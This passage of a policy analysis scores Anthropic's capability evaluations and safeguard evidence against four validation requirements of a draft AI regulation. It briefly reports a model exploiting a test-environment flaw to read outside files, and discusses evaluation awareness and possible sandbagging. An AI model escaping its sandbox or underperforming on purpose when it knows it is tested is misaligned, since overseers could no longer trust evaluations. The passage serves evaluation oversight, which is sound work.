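In the table, "not disclosed" means the information is missing from Mowshowitz's quotations or from Anthropic's September summary. The full cards may contain it, since the September card alone is more than 200 pages long. "Not met" means the available evidence shows a failure.

| Requirement | Biology exercise, Mythos 5.2 | ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
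| 1. Comparison with known cases | Not disclosed: no scores for teams already known to have or lack the expertise | Partly met: Mythos Preview is a known capable case, but there is no known incapable one |
| 2. Test built for a stated threat | Partly met: CB-2 names the capability, but no score marks the danger level | Not disclosed: no threshold or type of attacker |
| 3. Error limit, fresh tasks and elicitation record | Not disclosed: none of the three, although teams reported problems with tools | Not met: Anthropic had access to the tasks before it released the model |
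| 4. Revalidation | Partly met: Anthropic repeats the exercise on new models, but reports no new check against known cases | Partly met: Anthropic repeats the test on new models, but reports no new check against known cases |

The assessment clearly fails only the requirement for fresh tasks. Anthropic had worked with ExploitBench's creators to test Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.1's training data run to June 2026, so the model may have already seen some of the flaws it was tested on. That would probably have raised its score, so this failure does not undermine Anthropic's decision to keep strong safeguards.

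The September card also contains a real example of the overrides discussed earlier. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for Anthropic's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but simulated targets would make a low score just as hard to interpret, so Anthropic should also raise that objection when a result is reassuring.

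### Where the argument rests on safeguards

Anthropic could not use the draft's exception for cyberattacks or known biological weapons, however good its tests were, because it does not claim that the model lacks those capabilities. It would have to meet the general duty to show adequate safeguards, so failing a requirement on ExploitBench would have no legal effect. Regulators would need to examine the evidence for the safeguards instead.

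Some of that evidence is easier to collect. Fable uses classifiers, programs that screen requests for danger. A developer can test a classifier on requests that experts have labelled harmful or harmless, much as a lender compares good and bad borrowers. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch. The share of harmful requests that get through matters more for safety.

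If 100 of every million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. About 99 percent of the requests it blocks are therefore harmless, and one harmful request gets through. Loosening the classifier would help thousands of legitimate users but let more attackers through.

Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Because this finding is another claim of absence, its strength depends on how many independent attempts the testers made and how skilled they were.

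Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that many flagged requests go to less capable models. With Fable 5, Anthropic had Opus 5 answer requests it considered dual-use, including those about virology and toxicology. This arrangement works only if the weaker model cannot give dangerous help or has adequate safeguards of its own, so it still relies partly on the inability argument.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model only as not more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic says can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A model can be less capable than Fable 5 without being incapable. If a developer relied on the weaker model being incapable, the four requirements would apply to that model.

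Anthropic depends partly on vetting the organisations that use Mythos 5.2. A test of the model cannot show whether the vetting keeps out attackers or whether an approved organisation can prevent theft of its access.

### What outside evaluators found

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research. The assessment provides little evidence about the model's abilities in biology or cybersecurity. METR found the model substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

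METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of its summary. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR's observations date from September 23, almost seven weeks before the release, and concern a version that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". If Anthropic changed the model after that, the draft standard would require Anthropic to repeat any validation it used to support an inability claim.

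METR's earlier assessment of Mythos 5.1 shows how much an outside evaluator can depend on the developer. METR (2026) relied mainly on background information and material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests during 10 business days of access, half the time the EU Code suggests is enough for most evaluations. Anthropic responded in its September card that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment.

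There is more disagreement about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz reports that METR separately estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. He objects to Anthropic's decision that the model had not triggered its threshold for automated research.

One outside testing partner also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but a model that can read files outside a test might find the answers there. Evaluators would then need to check whether it had solved the tasks or looked up the solutions.

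The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) raises a different concern. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings for signs that it recognised a test. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant the recognition was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

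cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The 43 percent comes from audits of behaviour, so it does not show that Mythos 5.2 deliberately did badly in the biology exercise. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. But an inability claim needs evidence that the model tried its best during the capability test itself, and the audit figure makes that evidence more important.

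Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, may also request a broader external review of its risk reports. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not requested one for the August report. That report covered events only up to July 15, so a review of it would still have needed an update to cover Mythos 5.2.

### Evidence that would change the verdicts

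For requirement 1, Anthropic could ask a few experts known to have the relevant skills to write reports without the model, with as much time as they need. It could also commission reports from people known to lack those skills. The graders would score all the reports without knowing who wrote them. If the experts scored about 8 for feasibility and the others about 2, a score of 3 would be useful evidence of inability. If the experts also scored 3, the verdict would change from "not disclosed" to "not met", because the exercise could not detect the relevant expertise.

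ExploitBench already has a capable comparison model. To meet requirement 1, Anthropic would need to run the same procedure on a model that other evidence shows cannot build such attacks.

A short statement may be enough to fill the gap in requirement 2. For biology, Anthropic could publish the feasibility score at which it would consider CB-2 reached, along with its reasons and proof that it chose the score before the exercise. For ExploitBench, it would have to name the kind of attacker it had in mind and explain what score would indicate that the model is dangerous in that attacker's hands.

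Meeting requirement 3 would take more work. If Anthropic already has records of the biology tasks, prompts and tools, it could show that it met part of the requirement by publishing them or giving them to an auditor. It would also need to use the comparison with known experts to calculate an upper limit on missed capabilities. Repeating the exercise for the teams that had trouble with their tools would show whether those problems had lowered the scores.

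For ExploitBench, an outside evaluator could use flaws discovered after the model's training cutoff and keep them from Anthropic until the test was over. OpenAI's newer version of the benchmark includes flaws from July and August 2026, which are recent enough for Mythos 5.1. Testing this way would correct the failure on fresh tasks, but Anthropic would still have to supply the error limit and elicitation record.

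To meet requirement 4 in biology, Anthropic would have to repeat the comparison with known experts for each new model. It could also have the same graders score some of the old Opus 5.5 reports alongside the new ones, without telling them which model the writers had used. Otherwise, the rise from 8.4 to 15 working days could be partly due to a change in graders.

For ExploitBench, Anthropic would need to rerun both comparison models whenever it changed the tools, and keep a dated log of what each attempt cost. Mythos 5.2 is cheaper to use than Mythos 5.1, but a lower price per token does not necessarily make an attack cheaper, since a model may use more tokens on each attempt. Anthropic could therefore tell only from the recorded costs whether the draft's price trigger had been reached.
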